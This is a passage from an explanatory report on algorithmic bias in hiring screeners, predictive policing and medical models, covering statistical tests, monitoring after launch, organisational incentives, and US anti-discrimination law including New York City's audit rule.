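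Post-training has made openly biased answers much rarer in large models, and reasoning sharply reduces association scores in some of them. GPT-3.5's preference for White and male names in interview decisions did not appear in GPT-5.4-mini. But GPT-5.4-mini was tested with a short prompt that had no company description or strict quota, and adding this kind of detail brought back bias in models that had passed simpler tests. Association scores also remain high in some recent models.

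An employer can find out how a model behaves in its own setting by running matched résumés through the exact prompt it intends to use. It counts the pairs in which only the first group's applicant gets through, b, and those in which only the second group's does, c. Gao and colleagues used a standard test for such counts, McNemar's test:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. With a gap like GPT-3.5's, 200 pairs would produce counts of about 8 and 4 and a result of 0.75, which is too low to distinguish the gap from chance. With 1,000 pairs, the counts would be about 40 and 18 and the result 7.6. An employer that wants to detect a gap of two percentage points therefore needs closer to 1,000 pairs than 200.

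## Keeping a correction working after launch

When an employer corrects its screener and then finds no unjustified gap, that result applies only to the model, settings and pool of applicants it tested. All of these can change after launch, and recruiters may not use the tool's recommendations as the employer expected. WIDE+ (2025) reports that FINDHR, a European research project on discrimination in hiring, developed checks for use before and after launch because even well-tested systems may discriminate in real use.

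### When the applicants change

Suppose the screener invites 50% of group A's applicants. In group B, it invites 45% of applicants from the north and 25% of those from the south. At launch, most of group B's applicants come from the north. A year later, after the employer has advertised in the south, half come from each region.

| | From the north | From the south | Group B's selection rate | Impact ratio |
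|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 25% = 41% | 0.82 |
| A year later | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 25% = 35% | 0.70 |

The tool now fails the four-fifths rule, although the model has not changed and treats each region as before. A smaller share of the southern applicants may be suited to the job, or the model may never have learned to recognise good southern applicants. In the second case, the bias was there at launch, but too few southerners applied then for it to show.

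Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analyse the case in which only the base rates change. With p for the base rate and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, a group's selection rate is:

selection rate = p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups are suited to a job, and a tool selects 80% of suited and 20% of unsuited applicants in both groups. It selects 50% of each group. If the share of suited applicants in group B falls to 30%, the tool selects 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38% of that group, and the impact ratio drops to 0.76. Precision in group B drops from 80% to 63%. The error rates stay the same, so an employer whose standard was equal error rates would still meet it. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful tool can't keep selection rates equal through such a change unless the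 two groups' base rates happen to change together.

That is an argument for equal error rates where the population is likely to change. But the proof assumes that suited and unsuited applicants each look the same to the model as they did before, which may not hold if applicants start having chatbots write their résumés. The employer also couldn't verify the result, because it can't observe error rates among people it rejected. For employers that want equal selection rates, Asiaee and Aryan propose estimating the new base rates and resetting each group's cut-off, though American employers may not set different cut-offs by race or sex.

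*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) instead proposes training a model that stays fair whatever the mix of groups. In the example, however, the numbers in groups A and B may not have changed, so the guarantee would seem to help only if the developer had also treated the regions as groups.

Drift of this kind also shows up in real records. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained three models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, using records of operations that American veterans had in 2013. They then tested the models on another 1.6 million operations up to 2023, measuring accuracy each quarter. All three models were more accurate for women from the start, and the gap widened over time. The pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for white patients.

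### How long a failure can stay hidden

A fault that affects everyone is fairly easy to notice. Davis and colleagues mention a model for detecting sepsis that produced 43% more alerts in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic, and hospital staff temporarily disabled it. A fault that affects one group may barely change the totals, so somebody has to look for it, and that is slow when the group is small.

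Suppose a screener that used to select half of both groups now selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B. The number of applicants needed from each group to detect the gap is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, 1.96 is the usual threshold of the z-test, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. The result is about 385 people per group. Detecting a gap half as large, 50% against 45%, would take about 1,560 per group.

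An employer with 30 applicants from each group every month would need almost 13 months to reach 385 per group. By then the tool would have rejected about 38 more people from group B than it would have at group A's rate. Testing each month separately doesn't help much. With 30 people per group, the same gap gives a z of about 0.8, and a monthly test has only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting it. Even if the tool were fair, twelve monthly tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

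A running total of monthly figures has a different problem, because good months dilute the bad ones. If the tool selects half of each group for a year and then drops to 40% for group B for six months, group B's cumulative selection rate is still 46.7%, and z is 1.1. The last six months alone give a z of 1.9, just short of the threshold. The employer should therefore test recent applicants separately.

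Even very large organisations can have little data on small groups. Davis and colleagues had national records, but the only racial comparison they made was between Black and white patients. Their data include about 290 operations on Native American patients per quarter, and at the average rate only about seven of those would lead to pneumonia.

It is even harder to notice when applicants look the same but different ones are suited to the job, perhaps because the job itself has changed. In tests of machine-learning systems, *Available Guardrails* (2026) found that monitoring caught only 11.3% of small shifts of this kind within 2,000 checks.

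### Feedback loops

A model can also drift because its own decisions determine what data it gets next. Predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols, is the standard example. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes this feedback loop with a simple model of two areas and one patrol.

1. Each morning, the software picks an area at random, in proportion to its share of the recorded crimes.
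2. The patrol goes there and may discover a crime, with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. The software adds any discovered crime to the records. It learns nothing about the other area that day.
4. The area with the new record is slightly more likely to get the patrol the next morning.

If the true rates are 10% in area A and 11% in area B, and each area has half of the records, area B will supply 0.11/(0.11 + 0.10), or 52%, of the new records. Once it has 60% of all records, it will supply 62% of the new ones. Area B's share of new records is always larger than its share of old ones, so its share of the total keeps growing, and in the long run every patrol goes there. If the true rates are equal, the final split depends on luck and on the records the software started with, so any bias in the starting records can become permanent.

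Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop because they come in regardless of where police patrol, but in the model they don't eliminate the loop. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. If patrols go to area A 90% of the time, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in area B. In simulations with data from Oakland, California, this brought the allocation of patrols close to the true crime rates. The method works only if discovered and reported crimes both follow the true rates, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

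There is much less field evidence than theory. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyses a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, a random draw decided whether officers received a map of 20 small target areas chosen by an algorithm or one chosen by a human analyst. The racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. There were about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts', but the algorithm's areas also had more crime.

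The trial doesn't refute Ensign and colleagues, because the algorithm used burglaries and car crime, which police mostly learn about from victims, rather than crimes that patrols discovered. Both kinds of day took place in the same divisions, so a loop that built up over months could have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues are themselves pessimistic about systems that use arrests. Two of them also co-wrote a 2015 study of the trial, and several of its authors held a financial stake in the software company PredPol, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*.

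*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared PredPol's method with hot spot policing, an older practice that sends officers wherever recorded crime is densest. Patrols became more concentrated under both. PredPol's method divided police more evenly between Black and white neighbourhoods in five of eight settings, and in some settings the feedback loop sent more police to white neighbourhoods. According to the abstract, predictive policing amplified bias faster, but the share of police sent to each kind of neighbourhood usually changed fastest under hot spot policing based on the last month's crimes.

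These results support the existence of a feedback loop, but not the assumption that software makes it worse than the practice it replaces, or that it always harms the same group. The loop is strongest where a system learns mainly from cases it selected itself, as a screener does when the developer retrains it every year on the people it let through. If it invites few southerners, next year's records will contain few successful southerners. The developer can count each of them more heavily, for example by giving a hire from a group with a 25% chance of an invitation twice the weight of one from a group with a 50% chance. Weighting can't help applicants who had no chance of an invitation, which is another reason to invite some at random.

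### People who review the recommendations

Many employers rely on recruiters to catch a hiring tool's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that found only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review in 2024. Wilson and colleagues tested whether human review removes racial bias.

They recruited 575 people online in the United States to screen candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper, and got usable data from 528 of them. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three. Two belonged to white men and two to equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, while the fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Participants first chose without advice and then with recommendations from a simulated AI system, which was neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. The moderate bias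 copied the preferences of real language models or reversed them. Because participants had to choose three people, they normally had to favour one group, and over 1,526 scenarios an unbiased reviewer should have favoured white candidates about half the time. The results for high-status jobs were:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
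| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Completely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Completely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People reproduced moderate bias in the advice almost exactly and resisted complete bias only slightly. They often followed the advice even when they rated it as poor. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to shift choices by up to 13% against the usual stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

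The experiment probably overstates how far a recruiter would follow bad advice about unequal candidates. The four serious candidates were about equally good, so participants may have used the recommendation to break a tie. Most participants also had little or no experience of hiring. But a biased recommendation matters most in borderline cases, and a reviewer who sees only one list cannot know that the tool favours white candidates in three lists out of four.

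In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if the chosen applicant did well at a task or repaid a loan. Some got no AI advice, some got advice from a "generic" model that used sex and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and the rest got advice from a "fair" model that used neither. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

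The professionals followed the two models equally often. Without advice, they favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans, while the generic model turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. Unlike Wilson and colleagues' participants, these professionals often overrode the advice, partly to suit their own preferences, and most would have earned more by following it. In interviews, some said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override the model.

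Human review didn't reliably correct bias in either experiment, whether people followed the model's advice closely or not. Reviewers can still notice details of a single case that the model missed or misread, such as a qualification. To detect a pattern of bias, somebody has to count decisions by group, including the reviewers' own decisions. An employer could also have reviewers record a judgement before they see the model's recommendation, though neither experiment tested this.

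### Changes by suppliers and deployers

A supplier may replace the model behind a screening tool, and an employer that uses the tool online may not notice. The new version may be better overall but still change how the tool treats a particular group. Davis and colleagues ran a second copy of each surgical model and updated it whenever its predictions for patients as a whole became less reliable. The updates brought the accuracy gap between men and women nearly back to its original size for predictions of readmission, slowed the gap's growth for predictions of death, and made no difference for predictions of pneumonia.

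The gap between groups can narrow because a model has become worse for one of them. The original pneumonia model's risk estimates, for example, became less reliable for men but not for women, which narrowed the gap. An update then improved the estimates more for men than for women, and the gap widened again. Anyone who tracked only the gap would have preferred the worse model, so the log should show each group's figures separately.

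Employers may also make changes that weaken a correction. Adding a description of the company to a language model's prompt brought bias back in Karvonen and Marks's tests, and raising the cut-off score can lower the ratio of the groups' pass rates. Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and 50% of group A and 45% of group B pass, a ratio of 0.90. If the employer has fewer posts the next year and raises the cut-off until only 5% of group A pass, 3.8% of group B will pass, and the ratio will fall to 0.77 even if nobody's score has changed.

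British police returned to a lower match threshold in their facial recognition software to get more leads. Documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey show that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later. According to Techdirt's *UK Law Enforcement Pushed Hard To Maintain Access To Deeply Flawed Facial Recognition Tech*, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches producing a possible match from 56% to 14%.

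### A monitoring routine

These failures require different checks because a test on fixed résumés can't detect a change in the applicants, and a change in the model is slow to show up in selection rates.

| Check | What it can detect | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Matched résumés that differ only in the signs of group membership | A change in the model, prompt or settings | Before every planned change, and monthly in case the supplier has made one |
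| Selection rates by group, job and region | A change in the applicants | Monthly for a first look, with a formal test once enough new applicants have applied |
| Selection rates before and after human review | Reviewers who add bias or let it through | With each formal test |
| A fresh reading of randomly chosen rejected applications | Suited people whom the tool misses | Every month, in small numbers |

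For each decision, the employer should log the date, the job, the model version, the prompt, the cut-off, the score, the recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the reason for any override. Without the version and the cut-off, nobody can work out later when a fault began or whom it affected. The employer should also keep data on group membership separate from the files recruiters see, within the limits of privacy law.

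The employer should decide in advance what will halt the tool, because after a bad result there will always be a reason to wait for more data. Researchers have not settled this for medicine either. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists whether and when a change in fairness should pause a tool as unresolved. If a matched-résumé test finds a new gap after an update, the employer can go back to the previous version, provided the supplier still offers it.

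The usual 5% significance level may be too strict for selection rates. It limits false alarms, which take the employer some days of reading résumés, but it also leaves faults in place for longer, so applicants lose jobs. An employer that tests only for gaps against group B and accepts a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm needs about 220 people per group instead of 385. At 30 a month, that takes seven months instead of thirteen. A reasonable rule would be to stop automatic rejections when the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap passes this looser test, and have people read the files until someone has found the cause. The employer should track these reviewers' decisions too, since Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

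A small employer may never reach even 220. It will have to depend on matched résumés, fresh readings and its supplier's figures for the same model at other firms, if the supplier will share them.

Rejected applicants can find faults that don't show up in the numbers, but only if they know a tool was used. The employer should tell them this in the rejection letter, give the main reason for the result and name someone they can object to. If an applicant objects, someone who hasn't seen the score should read the application and be able to invite the applicant while the post is still open. The employer should log the outcomes by group, because a high share of successful objections from one group suggests a fault. A low number of objections is only weak evidence that the tool is working well, because many people won't bother or dare to object. The random fresh readings can help find the faults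 these people don't report.

Osoba and colleagues argue for supporting imperfect tools with procedures for oversight and compensation instead of relying on better technology alone. In hiring, this would mean that when one objection exposes a fault, the employer uses its log to find everyone affected since the last test that showed no fault, and reconsiders them too.

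## Why organisations leave bias in place

Most checks for bias need little more than arithmetic and a set of matched résumés. But an organisation will run them only if it wants to know whether its model is biased, and they will reduce bias only if someone there understands the results and has the authority to act on them.

### Reasons not to look

Korinek and Balwit observed that an operator may have too little incentive to find out about harm to others. For a made-up example, suppose an employer believes there is a 50% chance that the model it uses to screen job applicants is biased. If it is, rejected applicants will lose $600,000 in wages, and there is a 4% chance that some of them will find out and win $1 million from the employer. Testing the model costs $30,000, and repairing it costs $150,000. If the employer finds bias and does nothing, its chance of losing a lawsuit rises to 10%,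 because the test results are evidence against it.

| Employer's choice | Employer's expected cost | Applicants' expected loss of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | 50% × 4% × $1,000,000 = $20,000 | $300,000 |
| Test, but leave any bias in place | $30,000 + 50% × 10% × $1,000,000 = $80,000 | $300,000 |
| Test, and repair any bias | $30,000 + 50% × $150,000 = $105,000 | $0 |

The employer does best by not testing the model for bias, although testing and repairing it would save applicants far more than the work would cost. Testing without repairing costs the employer four times as much as not testing, partly because claimants in an American lawsuit can usually demand a company's internal documents. A company can have its lawyers commission the test in the hope of keeping the results confidential, but this may also keep the results from the engineers who could repair the model.

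If the test instead cost $5,000 and the repair $10,000, perhaps because the developer already had an equally accurate and less biased version, testing and repairing would be the cheapest choice, at an average of $10,000. At the original prices, testing and repairing is cheapest only when the chance of losing a lawsuit over an untested tool exceeds 21%.

In the United States, a record of trying to reduce bias can now also expose a company to political investigation. The Star's *Tech industry tried reducing AI's pervasive bias* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and ten other technology companies. The committee was investigating past efforts to "advance equity" in AI and to curb "harmful and biased outputs". The Commerce Department also deleted mentions of AI fairness and "responsible AI" from an appeal for collaborators,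 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025). American companies therefore have reason to keep few records, since they may have to answer to applicants' lawyers for bias they found and left in place, and to politicians for bias they tried to remove.

### The split between developer and deployer

When one company builds a system and another uses it, neither has everything it needs for a full audit. The developer of a hiring tool has the model, the training data and the scores. The employer knows whom it interviewed, whom it hired and how those hires did in the job, and it often holds the data on applicants' race and sex.

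With general-purpose models, the information needed to address bias can be split between companies. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) review 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. They note that a company that wants to audit its model for bias may need sensitive data that belongs to another company, whose application runs on the model. The application's developers, in turn, may know little about how the model's makers designed it. Deng and colleagues expect this split to become a bigger obstacle as more companies build products on other companies' models.

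Splitting hiring between a developer's tool and an employer's recruiters can also hide a disparity, because each company measures only its own step. Suppose the tool passes 60% of group A and 51% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.85. Recruiters then invite 50% of the applicants from group A who passed and 42.5% of those from group B, again a ratio of 0.85. The developer and the employer can each show that their step satisfies the four-fifths rule. But 30% of all group A applicants and 21.7% of all group B applicants get an interview, an overall ratio of 0.72, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

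If somebody complains, the developer can point out that the employer set the cut-off, decided how to use the scores and, in some cases, supplied the examples of good staff, as pymetrics's clients did. The employer can reply that it bought a tool that had passed an audit. Sarah Bana told Smith that buyers tend to take such audits at face value, and that firms often don't seem fully aware of how their screening affects the pool of applicants.

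A better contract could close part of this gap. LaCroix lists three information problems that economists have identified between principals and agents, and all three can affect an employer that buys a hiring tool.

| Problem | Example in hiring | What the contract could require |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse selection: the buyer can't judge quality before signing | The vendor's pooled figures look fine, but the model for this job has a large disparity | Results for each model and job, with the number of applicants in each group, and a trial on the employer's own applicants |
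| Moral hazard: the buyer can't observe what the seller does | The vendor replaces the model or stops testing it | Notice before every change, regular test results, and use of the old version until the employer has tested the new one |
| Non-verifiability: nobody can prove to a third party what happened | Each company blames the other | Logs of scores, versions and decisions, a measure and limit fixed in advance, and an outside auditor with access to both companies' records |

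Rishi Bommasani, also speaking to Smith, recommends that vendors measure adverse impact separately for each model and that employers ask for the results when they buy. The other terms follow from the theory, and little evidence supports them because, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, there has been relatively little research on dealings between companies in the AI supply chain.

The contract should also set a deadline for repairs, state who pays for them, and let the employer cancel if they fail. Otherwise an employer that finds bias will have paid for a tool it can't use, which gives employers another reason not to look for bias. A small employer may struggle to get any of these terms. According to Bana, most hiring vendors closely guard their data, and one small customer is unlikely to change that. Large employers, or small ones that buy together, might be able to negotiate more access.

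### What practitioners report

Researchers have been asking people who build AI about these obstacles since 2019. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) summarises the early work. Holstein and colleagues (2019) combined interviews with a survey of 267 machine-learning practitioners. They found that academics concentrated on algorithms for removing bias, while practitioners were more concerned with collecting better data and auditing systems when they had little information about which groups people belonged to. Several teams, including Rakova and colleagues (2021), reported that companies treated fairness as optional or left it until there was time.

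Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and managers who judged success by metrics had no obvious way to measure ethics. Because of frequent reorganisations, the workers also lost contacts and knowledge they relied on. Raising a concern could be personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

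Deng and colleagues found that much had improved between studies from before 2023 and later ones. In the earlier studies, many practitioners had never tested a system for fairness. Those who had were usually responding to a public incident or to one determined colleague, and some had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities". In the later studies, many described established testing procedures, specialised jobs and regular use of fairness toolkits. Some companies made documenting a model's behaviour count towards employees' performance targets. Most of this evidence comes from different people at different times, but one researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too described a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

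The low priority of this work has changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 studies, from the earliest to the most recent, report that companies put it behind building and releasing AI. The teams responsible for it are short of staff and have to fit into schedules and budgets that product teams set. In two recent studies, practitioners said that unreasonable deadlines had limited them to superficial checks for bias. Leaders often resisted the work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had the least time for it, even when their staff thought it mattered.

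In interviews with 26 software practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries, Boufaied and colleagues also found that fairness was often a lower priority than model performance, meeting deadlines and adding missing features. This is understandable from a product manager's position, because a customer will notice a missing feature on the first day but may never notice that a screener rejects too many suitable women.

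Companies also tend to start too late. Deng and colleagues warn against leaving work on bias until just before release or after it. Two weeks before launch, a team can still change a cut-off or rewrite a prompt, but it can't collect better labels and will struggle to argue for a different prediction target. The prediction target was the main cause of bias in the American health algorithm.

Lack of knowledge is an obstacle that more than 120 of the studies mention. Some practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, as Ted did with race. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. Some of Boufaied and colleagues' interviewees at first confused fairness with accuracy. But a company can train its staff or hire experts, so ignorance that lasts for years is partly a spending decision. Deng and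 colleagues found that companies in finance, human resources and health care, where laws on discrimination or privacy already apply, often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

Most practitioners seem to care about bias. In a survey by Jakesch and colleagues (2022), AI practitioners tended to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public cared more about safety and privacy. But an engineer who thinks a model is biased can seldom delay its release, and whoever can delay it is usually responsible for meeting the launch date.

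These studies are good evidence that the obstacles exist, but weaker evidence of how common they are. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Only 9 of the 161 studies included participants from Asia, and most did not focus on generative AI. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company sells AI, though the findings are unflattering to the industry.

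### What has happened to responsible-AI teams

Korinek and Balwit note that social norms affect a corporation only through the people in it. Many AI companies therefore set up ethics or "responsible AI" teams, whose members are supposed to notice harms that product teams would miss. But a company can dissolve such a team quickly. Fortune (2023) reported that ethics researchers were among the first to lose their jobs when technology companies began cutting costs. Twitter eliminated its ethical AI team in November 2022, less than a week after Elon Musk became chief executive. The team had expected this and hurried to publish months of research in the weeks before he took over.

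More recent changes are harder to interpret. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and into the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Some people inside Google worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. The move could conceivably bring the team closer to senior decision-makers, but it also puts it under managers whose job is to defend the company to governments.

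Other cases reveal less about bias. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. The team assesses catastrophic risks, not unfair treatment of groups. *Google scraps diversity hiring goals* (Liedtke, 2025) reported that Google dropped some of its diversity hiring targets in February 2025, but those targets concerned its own workforce, not its products.

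There is clear evidence of political pressure and reorganisation, but no clear evidence that large developers have stopped testing for bias. The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe more specialised roles and routine testing up to August 2025. A company could keep those roles but give the people in them less say, which would be hard to see from outside.

### Commercial reasons to reduce bias

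Companies sometimes reduce bias without a court order. Practitioners told researchers that they could win over their managers by arguing that the work would take little effort, that it would protect long-term profits and reputation, that customers wanted it, or that regulation required it or soon would. Customer demand can have a quick effect. In two of the studies, work on explaining models' decisions gained support once managers saw that customers wanted it. Employers that asked for bias results might have a similar influence on vendors of hiring tools.

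Google asked the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk to help make its AI products more inclusive, according to The Star. Monk developed the Monk Skin Tone Scale, a range of skin tones that developers can use to check whether image software works for everybody. Outside researchers found bias in the American health algorithm, and its maker confirmed their findings using its own data. Changing what the algorithm predicted then removed most of the bias.

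Commercial pressure works best when the people a product fails are also the people who pay for it. Someone whose phone takes poor pictures of dark skin can buy another phone. A rejected job applicant is not the customer of the company that sells the hiring tool, and usually can't choose which tool an employer uses. A company that worries mainly about its reputation may also settle for looking fair. Deng and colleagues describe research in which companies adopted fairness tools largely for public relations and did little about the harm.

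Some attempts to reduce bias also make a product worse. Boufaied and colleagues cite earlier research in which changes to models and data improved fairness scores but unintentionally harmed the software's functionality and user experience. A product manager may therefore have a legitimate reason to resist such a change.

### Whether a biased model is fairer than people

An employer can admit that its tool is biased and still defend it by arguing that recruiters are more biased. If recruiters' decisions have an impact ratio of 0.65 and the tool's have a ratio of 0.75, handing decisions back to recruiters until the tool reaches 0.80 would harm the people the employer wants to protect. This argument is serious, and an employer can check the facts it depends on.

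The evidence does not show that models are generally fairer or less fair than people, and in these studies the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice between a model and a person. In the experiment with made-up applications, American employers contacted applicants with White names more often than those with Black names, by about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 had almost the same gap, but later models either favoured Black names or had no clear gap. At the American firm that Li and colleagues studied, one model selected a much smaller share of Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, and another selected a much larger share. In Amsterdam, correcting the model gave it a bias like the caseworkers'.

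The comparisons are also imperfect. The language models judged each application from a short prompt, whereas the employers in the résumé experiment had real vacancies to fill and other applicants to consider. The figures for the American firm show who was selected, but not whether equally good applicants had equal chances. A model that treats similar applicants alike could still select fewer Black applicants than a recruiter who makes an effort to include them.

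A model can be less biased on average than the recruiters it replaces and still expose more applicants to bias. Suppose each of ten recruiters reads a tenth of the applications, and two of them reject most applicants from group B. An applicant from group B has an 80% chance of a fair reader, and one who gets a biased reader may get a fair one at the next firm. If the employer replaces all ten recruiters with a model that is moderately biased against group B, the overall disparity may be smaller, but every applicant from the group now faces bias, perhaps at every firm that uses the same vendor. One model is easier to test and repair than ten recruiters, but that helps only if the employer tests and repairs it.

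An employer that shows its tool is fairer than its recruiters has a good reason not to return to the old process, but this doesn't justify keeping that version of the tool if a fairer one is available at little cost. Being fairer than the recruiters is therefore a minimum standard, and an employer has to measure bias in its recruiters' decisions to know whether the tool meets it.

### Arrangements with some evidence behind them

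Deng and colleagues recommend making checks for bias part of ordinary product reviews and release gates, where a product must pass certain tests before it can go ahead. They also want companies to name who is responsible for the results, provide staff, and give employees a way to raise concerns with someone senior. They reason that managers easily drop optional work when time runs short. The interviews support this, but only 2 of the 161 studies included controlled experiments, so nobody can say how much bias such arrangements remove.

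Amsterdam's Smart Check is one of the few documented cases in which an organisation had tests before release, a budget and an official who could end the project. These safeguards kept a biased model out of regular use but did not address the caseworkers' own bias. A private company, which doesn't answer to voters, might have accepted the pilot's results.

Whoever is responsible for reducing bias has to be independent of the people who benefit from it. Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher facial recognition threshold to reduce bias, but soon reversed the order. The council represents the chiefs of the forces that wanted more leads. A company can expect a similar outcome if its head of sales decides whether a screening tool is fair enough to release.

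Some researchers propose algorithm review boards, which would be modelled on the boards that approve medical research and could include outside experts and people the system affects. Deng and colleagues report that such boards are still rare and often lack clear authority, money or a place in the development process. Korinek and Balwit suggest impact assessments like those for motorways and pipelines, which companies could also carry out voluntarily. Both ideas could turn into box-ticking, as practitioners in several studies feared their own reviews already had, mainly because they had too little time to do them properly. Any of these arrangements probably needs a budget for staff and time to work, though Amsterdam's experience suggests that a budget is not enough.

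The most direct evidence is for outside access. It allowed people with no stake in the product to ask a question that the company had not asked. They found bias in the health algorithm, and that finding led to a much less biased version. They also found disparities that did not show in pymetrics's pooled figures.

These successes may not be typical. Companies that open their records are probably more willing than most to hear bad news, and researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds bias than one that doesn't. Access is also less useful when the company controls the terms. Deng and colleagues warn that an evaluator is not truly independent when the company chooses to commission the assessment and pays for it. Agreements with outside researchers should therefore deny the company a veto over their findings, as pymetrics's agreement did.

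A large company could test these arrangements on some of its products first. It could give a randomly chosen half of its product teams a release gate and an independent reviewer, then have outsiders measure the disparities in every team's products a year later.

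## Laws, audits and lawsuits

In the cost example above, leaving the hiring tool untested was the employer's cheapest choice. Testing and repairing it would become the cheapest only if the chance of losing a lawsuit over an untested tool rose from 4% to more than 21%. Lawmakers can give employers a reason to test by making such lawsuits easier to win, fining employers that don't test, or keeping untested tools off the market. American and European lawmakers have tried versions of all three, but enforcement has been weak or has not started.

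### Intent and effect

American employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when an employer tells its screener to mark down women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a group without a good enough reason, whatever the employer intended. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds. The rule excludes more women than men, so it is lawful only if the business needs it.

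The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power required diplomas and test scores that excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and it had not shown that either predicted who would do the work well. Congress later wrote the doctrine into the Civil Rights Act. A claim has three steps:

1. The applicant shows a significant disparity, names the practice responsible and shows that the practice caused the disparity.
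2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

A law against only intentional discrimination would not cover most biased software. Ted deleted race from his data because he wanted a fair screener, and pymetrics tried to debias every model it sold. Disparate impact law can cover both cases, but an applicant must first show a disparity, which requires other applicants' results as well as her own. The employer and the vendor hold those results, and she may not know that software scored her.

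### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, was the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial products, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). An employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year and post a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool and how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

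The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool accepts or rejects people, the ratios compare selection rates. If it gives scores, the city's rules have the auditor compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a disparity near the top of the ranking. In a made-up example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and recruiters interview the 200 people with the highest scores.

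| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 520 | 480 | 0.92 |
| Score in the top 200 | 140 | 60 | 0.43 |

The employer would publish a ratio of 0.92, even though a woman has less than half a man's chance of an interview. In some circumstances, the rules also let an employer rely on data pooled from several employers, which can hide a position that fails, as pymetrics's pooled figures did.

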